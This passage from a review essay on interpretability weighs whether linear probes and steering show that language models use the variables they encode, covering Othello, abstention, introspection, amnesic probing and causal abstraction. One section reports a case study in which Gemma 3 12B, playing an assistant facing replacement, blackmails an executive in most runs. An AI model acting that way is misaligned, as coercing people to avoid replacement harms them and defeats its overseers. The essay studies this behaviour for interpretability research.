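Nanda and Lee (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the second worry. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose to about 99% by the fourth layer, and adding the probe's directions to the model's internal state changed the predicted moves. Whether a move is legal depends on whose discs surround the square, and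 colour matters only because it determines whose they are. The model had therefore stored the board in the form its next computation needs, as we would expect from the training argument.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how much of the linear probe's accuracy could be explained by a simpler record of the board in which discs never change colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and the best possible score, so the model keeps track of captures. Both results concern what the model's states contain rather than how the model uses them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025)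 summarises the accepted account of that use, in which the model first updates its board and then derives the legal moves from it.

Othello is a favourable case for the view, though. The board and the player to move fully determine which moves are legal, and the model had nothing else to learn. No comparable state fully determines whether a language model answers a question or declines it.

### Confidence and abstention in four phases

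Kumaran and colleagues studied that decision in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and made the most developed case for control in a general-purpose model. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", each converted to multiple choice with four options.

In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers defined a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled using other questions to match the model's actual accuracy. This measure could not reflect a decision to abstain, because abstaining was not yet possible. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

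The second phase added option 5, for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer (in fact they all had one) and recommended option 5 whenever none was clearly right. GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

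where σ is the logistic function from the probe formula and difficulty is GPT-4o's average accuracy on the question over 20 runs. First-phase confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question, its topic or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia. Its standardised effect was about ten times as large as theirs.

The researchers calculated from this fit that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although the prompt named no threshold. The figure was 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. GPT-4o's figure is less certain than it appears, because the published coefficients for a fit using confidence alone give a halfway point of 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. Confidence alone also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The result holds only for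 models that abstain, and the researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on just 4% of the questions.

In the third phase, they intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states are open to inspection. For each question, they recorded the state at the last token before the answer and calculated a margin, the model's confidence in its best option minus its confidence in abstaining. They selected 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions from those the model had answered correctly. The steering vector was the average state for the high-margin questions minus the average state for the low-margin ones. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the state, multiplied it by factors between 0.5 and 2, and added it to or subtracted it from the state at a single layer while the model answered 500 other questions.

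Steering had its largest effect at layer 31. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with about 28% without steering. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between those extremes, so the vector was not simply damaging the model. A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence between the answers and abstention, and 26.2% to a change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same confidence.

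In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The threshold and first-phase confidence had similarly strong effects on GPT-4o's choices. GPT-4o did not follow the instruction literally. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it should have answered, but it was equally likely to abstain. Gemma hardly reacted to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the most effective one.

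Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models form an internal estimate of confidence and compare it with a threshold to decide whether to abstain. The second and fourth phases of their study fit this conclusion well, but they show only that confidence predicts abstention under different instructions. The claim that confidence controls abstention depends on the steering in the third phase.

### Did the steering move confidence or the answer scores?

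The steering vector contrasts a preference for answering with a preference for abstaining, at the very position where the model is about to print a digit from 1 to 5. It could therefore have moved the scores of those digits without going through anything that deserves the name of confidence. If no later layer reacted to the added vector v, its effect on the score of digit i relative to the score of "5" would be, leaving out normalisation,

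change in (zᵢ − z₅) = α(uᵢ − u₅) · v

where u is the fixed vector for each token. All 50 of the selected questions had received a real answer, but the low-margin group gave abstention an average probability of 0.27, against 0.12 in the high-margin group. The difference between the groups may therefore include a component that directly lowers the score of "5".

Several features of the study bear on this possibility.

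| Feature of the study | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Options 1 to 4 were about equally common in both groups | A push towards one particular digit | A push towards all four and away from "5" |
| Both groups contained only correct answers | A contrast between right and wrong answers | A contrast between answering and abstaining |
| The 500 test questions were new | A vector that fits only certain questions | What the vector represents |
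| The mediation analysis allowed for difficulty | Easy questions producing both the shift in confidence and the answers | Whether the "confidence" in the analysis is separate from the choice |

The peak at layer 31 is stronger evidence, because Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a vector that acted only on the final scores should do at least as well near the end of the network. Kumaran and colleagues infer from the peak that confidence is a variable upstream of the scores. But the supplementary plot they cite for the peak covers layers 30 to 40, so it does not show the effect of the same push in later layers. The upstream variable could also be an early leaning towards answering or abstaining, instead of confidence, which the remaining layers amplify.

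The mediation analysis cannot distinguish between these readings because its measure of confidence comes from the output. The mediator is the change in the highest probability among options 1 to 4 minus the change in the probability of "5". Gemma always printed the most probable digit, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than the best option. The mediator is therefore a graded measure of the decision itself. Without steering, the best option had an average probability of 0.37 and abstention 0.25, a margin of 0.12. Each unit of steering moved the margin by about 0.11, so two units in the low-confidence direction were enough to reverse it on a typical question. A vector that only raised the score of "5" would also have reversed it, and much of its effect would have counted as mediated by confidence.

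The study also reports no comparison with a random vector of the same length, or with one built from the token vectors of the digits. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* makes the first comparison for a related vector, which separates questions a model can answer from those it cannot. On questions where the three models had been wrong and inconsistent, steering along this vector raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while random directions with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Random pushes are therefore unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one in Gemma 3 27B. But the related vector has the same ambiguity, because the models had abstained on most of the "unanswerable" questions used to build it.

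Another result supports Kumaran and colleagues' account. They trained probes on Gemma's states from the first phase, when option 5 (abstaining) was not yet available, and these states predicted which questions the model would later decline. Some of the information relevant to abstaining is therefore present before the model can abstain. But the result also complicates their account, because their two measures of confidence do not capture everything the model relies on to abstain. After they controlled for both the confidence measure and the model's verbal rating of its answer, the states still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, and the researchers could not identify the source.

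A more decisive experiment would be to build the vector from first-phase states and add it in the second phase, or to give abstention a different digit and check whether the old vector still works. The steering shows that something in Gemma's middle layers controls whether it abstains. It is plausible but unproven that this variable is confidence rather than a leaning towards one kind of answer.

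### Evidence and gates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies a different decision in the same model and traces more of the computation leading to it. The experimenters told Gemma 3 27B that they would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one. To inject a thought, they added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream at layer 37. Across 500 concepts, the model reported about 39% of the injections, and it never reported one when there was none.

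They first tested whether a single readable direction determined the answer. They divided the concepts into those the model often detected and those it rarely did, and used the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the direction. When they gave the often-detected concepts the other group's values along this direction, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept the original values along it and swapped the rest of the vector instead, detection fell to 44.4%. The direction therefore influences the decision, but the rest of the vector matters almost as much. In some pairs of exactly opposite vectors, both vectors triggered detection, which a simple threshold along one line could not produce.

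To find the mechanism, the researchers used transcoders. These are trained stand-ins for the MLPs that break their computation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ranking the features by how strongly they favoured "No" over "Yes", the researchers took the top 200 as candidate gates. The gates lie mainly in layers 45 to 61. The strongest, a feature at layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and falls silent as the injection grows, whichever way the vector points. Earlier features, most numerous at layer 38, become more active as the injection grows, and they suppress the gates. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others to general patterns such as interjections. The proposed route is:

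injection → evidence carriers rise → gates fall → the default "No" weakens → "Yes"

This is literally gating, since one group of features switches another off. In the main test, the experimenters reset the gates during an injection to the values they have without one, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The study calls this reset ablation, although the features keep their ordinary activity. When the experimenters instead copied gate values from injected runs into runs without an injection, detection rose to at most 25.1%. So the gates are necessary for most detections, but opening them is only partly sufficient.

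The first result is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen the gates for favouring "No", and restoring them naturally brought "No" back. But removing the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so a direct effect on the relevant score was evidently not enough to give a feature control. An independent search also led to the same place. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output with its average output when nothing was injected lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer, while removing whole attention layers had little effect.

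The gates control whether the model reports an injection much more than whether it can identify the injected concept. When the experimenters made the model begin its reply with "Yes" and name the concept, it was right 57.7% of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. The injected vector therefore affects these two decisions by largely separate routes.

Training appears to have created the gates, which fits the argument that training favours states later layers can use. Before assistant training, the model reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were, and its strongest gate responded much more weakly. Reducing the assistant-trained model's tendency to refuse requests made it report more injections but left the gate's pattern intact.

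The earlier half of the route is less certain. For six example concepts, removing all the evidence carriers roughly doubled the strongest gate's activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Removing features only weakly linked to the gate had little effect. But the researchers had selected the carriers for their effect on this gate, and removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, each with a small share of the evidence. A probe could read an injected concept from a handful of them, but removing that handful would hardly change the decision.

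## The view that many readable variables are by-products or records

Training neither preserves nor removes a component that no later layer uses. Early additions to the residual stream stay there by default, and erasing them does little to improve the model while the state has room for everything else. A middle-layer state therefore probably contains a good deal of information about the input that no later layer uses.

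When a network mixes information about its input, more variables can become readable. A linear probe can compute many functions of an input from a few thousand random non-linear combinations of it, which is why Alain and Bengio could read digits from an untrained network. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. For example, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so a probe for grammatical role can beat guessing by detecting position. A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself from raw information about the input. On this view, we should expect probes to succeed whether or not the network uses the variable.

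### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They then probed the trained networks for tense on other sentences, some in the past tense and some in the present.

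In one of the networks, the probe decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 82.9% in a comparison network trained on the same number of mixed-tense pairs. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and the object. The models tested were recurrent networks and a simple sum of word vectors, all much smaller than today's transformers, but the design isolates the question well.

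Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on an earlier task. When networks with full training data started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Tense was presumably useful for the earlier task and remained readable although it was irrelevant to the new one. Similarly, a variable that helped a chat model predict web text may survive assistant training without affecting the assistant's decisions.

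Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to remove the influence of earlier training. Networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it had nothing to do with the answer. The probe did worse on networks with smaller states, even though these performed the main task equally well. A smaller state apparently keeps less incidental information, and a state of several thousand numbers has room for a lot of it.

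### When the probe learns the task itself

In those experiments the information was at least present in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined a more basic worry, that the information may come from the probe. If a state still identifies the word it came from, a probe with enough capacity and training data can memorise that "dog" is a noun. High accuracy would then reflect what the probe memorised rather than grammatical information in the network.

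Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

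Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear probe learned random labels nearly as well as real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

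*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but always has the same label in the control task. Pure memorisation is the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one, so the subtraction compares two different kinds of problem.

Later researchers have designed controls for the specific confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUROC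 margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Controls like these can show that the probe did not invent the information, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it.

### Erasing a property from the state

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used linear classifiers to remove a property from the final states of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a classifier to read the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left, repeating this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked whether BERT could still predict the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

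| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
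| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows support the by-product view most clearly. A probe could read phrase boundaries well from the final state, but erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six is too few to measure a correlation precisely.

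The upper rows are harder to interpret. To erase grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's state, which would disable almost any computation. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. They then tried a more selective method, which removes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average states. With this method, erasing fine-grained parts of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT does use the property, but the loss is about 29 percentage points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

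They did not have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries. But the erasure did no damage, so removing too much information can't explain that result. Removing too little could, because the procedure erases only what a linear classifier can read.

Comparisons between models also count against treating probe accuracy as a measure of use. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from 32 language models. They also tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Probe accuracy did not significantly predict a model's score on this test (p = 0.12 for the standard probe). For subject–verb agreement and another difficult construction, they also checked whether the probe had found the one grammatical link that mattered. The probe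 and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40% to 60% of cases. These results show that a more accurate probe need not go with better model performance. They don't show that any of the models ignores grammatical structure, because the researchers did not intervene on the models.

### An arithmetic model that does not pass on its intermediates

In natural language it is hard to say exactly which intermediate variables a model ought to compute. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, therefore chose a task with an exact formula. They trained a transformer with ten layers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and print the digit of N at that position in base B:

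y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15 mod 16, which is 15. Three separately trained copies of the model averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

The formula suggests an order of steps, and linear probes found every quantity in it. At the token that holds D, the probes explained all of the variance in B^D (R² = 1.00) and 96% of the variance in the quotient. A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% and 50%, respectively. These results make it seem that the model works out the quotient at the D token and passes it to the positions that print the answer.

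Those positions read the D token through attention, so Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values those positions received from it with ones from a donor run. If the route carried the quotient, a donor with N = 200 should change the answer in the example from 15 to 12, because 200/16 is 12.5. But when the donor differed only in N or only in B, the model kept its original answer in 100% of cases. When the donor differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The digit position is therefore the only information carried by this route that affects the answer.

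A wider search suggested that the three inputs travel mostly separately. Darade and Thorat kept only the attention connections whose removal hurt performance, about a fifth of the candidates, and the reduced model still reached 93.4%. In this model, N, B and D reached the output positions by separate routes and met only there.

The architecture and the format of the input partly explain why a probe can read the quotient at the D token, since some of the quantities were nearly as readable before training as after it. Darade and Thorat also suggest that, because every position shares the same weights, a computation the model needs at the output positions may also produce related quantities at other positions.

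They show only that the answer does not depend on the quotient readable at the D token. They did not analyse the computation at the output positions, where the model may well follow the formula. This is a particularly clean example of a by-product because the model solves the task, the candidate variables are exact, and the intervention could have shown an effect, as it did for D.

### Directions that read better than they steer

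General-purpose language models give less tidy results. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and took a probe that separated true statements from false ones at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.98. To divide its direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

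h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and each fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current state. Training penalises active features, so most strengths are zero for any one input. The dictionary here had 16,384 features.

The researchers ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's direction w, measured by |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how much a small change in fᵢ shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped.

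| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first two rows support the by-product view, but the fourth weakens that support. Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as far as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. However, a feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's reading, so a perfectly aligned feature that is rarely active contributes almost nothing. When the researchers took activity into account, removing the features that contributed most to the reading also flipped the most answers. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the truth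 direction does influence the answer. The study mainly shows that alignment alone is a poor way to identify the features responsible. These results come from one model and one layer.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a wider gap between reading and steering. They studied a known pattern in human gambling, in which people tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a loss they have had to settle. They wrote matched prompts describing open and settled outcomes, and calculated the difference between Gemma 3 4B's average states at layer 18 for the two kinds of prompt. In a validation set of 756 pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction in 91.1% of cases. In the prompts that asked the model to bet or invest, the figure was 80.6%.

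They then pushed the model along the direction while it chose a stake between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every push strength. The average stake rose by 7 francs under a push of 50 towards "settled" and by 12 francs under an equal push towards "open", so reversing the push did not reverse the effect. Matched pairs that differed more along the direction also did not tend to differ more in their stakes (r = 0.07).

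A further test limits what this result can show. The researchers asked the model to classify each outcome as settled or open, a judgement that should depend on this variable if any does. A push of 100 towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and the model was barely better than chance even without steering. The variable may be irrelevant to the stakes, or a push at one layer and one token may be too weak to change how the model uses it.

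Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured both decoding and steering for relations such as "Paris is part of France" in four models and five domains. They derived a direction for each parent category, such as France. Their decoding score is the share of cases in which these directions identify the right parent from the model's state. For the causal score, they subtracted the "France" direction and added the "Germany" direction at every layer, then counted how often Germany became more probable than France.

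The two scores differed most in Qwen3 14B, where they averaged 0.74 for decoding and 0.35 for causal effect (0.80 and 0.12 for organisms). In Llama 3.2 3B, the averages were 0.84 and 0.57. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B (0.001, against 0.56 for the real ones), so the causal scores reflect more than disruption. Assistant training also seems to widen the gap, since in the Llama 3 family it lowered decoding scores by 0.04 to 0.05 and causal scores by 0.07 to 0.10.

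But the gap does not show that Qwen3 14B ignores what kind of organism a dolphin is. Sakata and colleagues tested only relations that the model had already answered correctly, so some part of its state must carry the information. The readable direction may be a spare copy, or may capture only part of what the model uses. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. In a separate test that swapped parents from the same branch, such as Japan and China, the new parent became the top choice in 32.7% of cases in Qwen3 14B, compared with a range of 31.1% to 37.5% across all four models.

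In a case study by a single researcher, Gemma 3 12B played an AI assistant that faced replacement and had discovered an executive's affair. Given the same prompt each time, it chose blackmail in about two thirds of runs. At the end of the model's written reasoning, a probe could predict the choice with an AUROC of about 0.74. Pushing the model's activations against the probe's direction lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a change within the noise. Removing the direction from all 48 layers eliminated blackmail only because the model produced gibberish in every run.

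A second direction had a much larger effect. The researcher built it from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing the same situation in a desperate tone and a calm one. A moderate push towards calm at layer 16 cut the blackmail rate to 13% without making the text less coherent, and a push towards desperation raised it to 80%. Doubling the push towards calm eliminated blackmail, and 73% of the outputs stayed coherent. Pushes of the same size in four random directions left no coherent outputs.

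This one case is only weak evidence for the obvious reading that the first direction records a choice and the second helps to produce it. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so the rise from 67% to 80% amounts to two or three runs. The moderate push, which gave the cleanest result, was not compared with a push of the same size in a random direction. The two directions also have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so every push towards calm was also a substantial push against blackmail along the direction that seemed not to work. The difference may come from the layer or the strength of the push rather than from emotion. At most, the case shows that pushing along a direction that predicts a choice is not always a good way to change that choice. Whether this holds for any other model or scenario is unknown.

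### Unused for which decision?

Defenders of the control view have a good reply to many of these results. A researcher usually tests one answer, but a language model learns to predict every token in a text. The state at position i can affect the prediction at that position and at all later ones, so the training signal that reaches it is a sum:

∂E/∂hᵢ = ∂Eᵢ/∂hᵢ + ∂Eᵢ₊₁/∂hᵢ + ∂Eᵢ₊₂/∂hᵢ + …

Here Eₜ is the error in the prediction made at position t. The first term may be zero while a later one is not. After "The keys", a model doesn't need information about grammatical number to continue with "to the cabinet", but it needs that information to choose "are" afterwards. An experimenter who erased the information and checked only the next word would wrongly call the information a by-product.

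A model may use a variable for one task but not for another. In the main experiment of Elazar and colleagues, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it had little use for the structure of the sentence. When they hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4. These effects are small but consistent with BERT using phrase boundaries to guess a missing word. Erasing the boundaries also did more harm at the middle layers than at the end of the network. Lepori and colleagues likewise found that a variable irrelevant to one arithmetic task was essential to another.

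So a claim that a variable is unused is incomplete unless it specifies the decision. The experiment supports the claim that BERT's last layer does not need phrase boundaries to reproduce a visible word, but not the broader claim that BERT does not use them. Likewise, a variable's usefulness for some later token is no evidence that it controls the decision a researcher cares about, such as whether a model will resort to blackmail.

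The reply is also weaker where a model has little else to do. The arithmetic transformer outputs only two digits, and Darade and Thorat tested both, so there is no later text in which the quotient at the D token could matter. However, they trained the model with N, B and D in all six orders and ran these tests on only one, so the model might still use the quotient when D comes earlier in the prompt.

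## The view that a successful intervention still leaves the question open

Defenders of the two views so far disagree about how often interventions succeed, but they mostly agree that if changing a variable changes the decision, the network uses that variable. Other researchers doubt this inference. Pushing a car makes it move, but doesn't show what normally makes it move. Likewise, changing a model's behaviour with an artificial state doesn't show what normally produces that behaviour. To conclude that the network itself uses the variable, the experimenter also has to assume that ordinary inputs change the state in a similar way and that the later layers respond through their usual mechanism.

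### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction, the formal theory behind interchange interventions, defines when a network implements an algorithm. A map links each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's state. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing any variable has the same effect on the answer as changing the linked part of the state. The two must agree under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs, which is a much stricter test than a probe has to pass.

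The link depends on an alignment map φ, a reversible function that re-expresses the state so that each variable has its own block of coordinates. An interchange then takes the form

h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

where "swap" replaces one block of the base run's coordinates with the source run's. In DAS, φ is a rotation, but the definition allows any reversible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition empty. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. Some φ will align them perfectly, provided that:

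- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different states, so it loses no information about the input;
- at every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. The second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but it seems to hold in practice. Together they suggest why such a map can exist. If every input produces a distinct state, a flexible enough map can identify which inputs the swapped pieces came from, then send the mixture to a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself would then be carrying out the algorithm, regardless of what the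 network computes.

Experimenters can also train such maps. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality task that Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS. Interchange accuracy again dropped at the third layer with linear maps, but it was nearly perfect at every layer when the map was a reversible neural network. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even when the network being studied had random weights.

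They then tested the Pythia language models on indirect object identification. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, for example, the model should continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for this task perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps also aligned it, though less closely, with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. These cases don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so in practice the problem also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply.

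A better test set exposes some of this problem. The learned maps generalised to ordinary held-out examples but failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues liken it to extreme overfitting.

The usual answer is to allow only linear maps, because a rotation is too simple to do much of the task itself. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance during training, as it should. However, this restriction assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, which an experimenter might have wanted to find out. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so they too may have supplied part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they cannot formally justify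 the preference.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

In 2024 Makelov and others showed that a single direction, the simplest kind of linear map, can also mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) restates Makelov's example, a network whose state has three numbers, x, y and z. The network copies its input, −1 or +1, into both x and z, and always leaves y at 0. Its output is 2y + z.

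So only z carries the input to the output. x is disconnected because the output does not depend on it, and y is dormant because no input changes it. The base input −1 gives the state (−1, 0, −1) and the output −1, while the source input +1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output +1.

Suppose we interchange the two runs along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no z component. The runs differ by (2, 0, 2), and the component of that difference along this direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched state is therefore (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1. The answer has flipped completely, although z still has its old value. The difference in x set the size of the patch, and the patch changed the output through y, which no input ever moves. Someone who looked only at the answer would conclude that the variable lies in x and y.

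Makelov and others reported a similar result in a language model doing indirect object identification. Patching along a direction in one MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching that whole MLP raised it by 8%. They also found a direction in the residual stream that they judged faithful to the model's computation, and argued that directions there are less prone to the illusion.

Wu and others replied in the same year. They disputed how often such cases arise in practice, and held that well-supported ones would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". (Atticus Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS, is an author of both papers.)

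The two sides are partly answering different questions. The network does have a route from y to the output, and an engineer could use it to control the network, so Wu and others are right that the intervention reveals something about the network's structure. But y is 0 on every input, so it can't explain any decision the network makes without intervention. Makelov and others therefore have the stronger point about whether a readable variable controls a decision, though their example doesn't show how common the problem is.

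### States that ordinary inputs never produce

The patched state (0, 1, −1) matches no input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions often produce such states. If all the natural states of one class lie within a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the circle's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at its top gives a state r√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle. The same problem arises for almost every shape except a box aligned with the swapped coordinates. The study also measured three methods in language models: adding a difference between average states, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

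Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the later layers, but others activate a hidden pathway. The study illustrates this with a three-unit network that outputs "class A" whenever any unit is active. The third unit is active only when the first two numbers of the state add up to more than the last two, which never happens in a natural state. An experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each of two class B states.

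| Original state | Patched state | Active unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | the third, which no natural state activates | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | the first, which natural class-A states activate | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, and only one success uses a natural route. The answers alone can't tell the experimenter which is which.

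A partial remedy is to train DAS with a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a mild penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. But the penalty discourages every departure from that average equally, and even a small one may activate a hidden unit.

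Steering can move activations much further from natural states. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In one model, the prompt listed English words with their Spanish translations. They shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then added the function vector to see whether it restored the correct answer. They did the same in a second model for converting verbs to the past tense.

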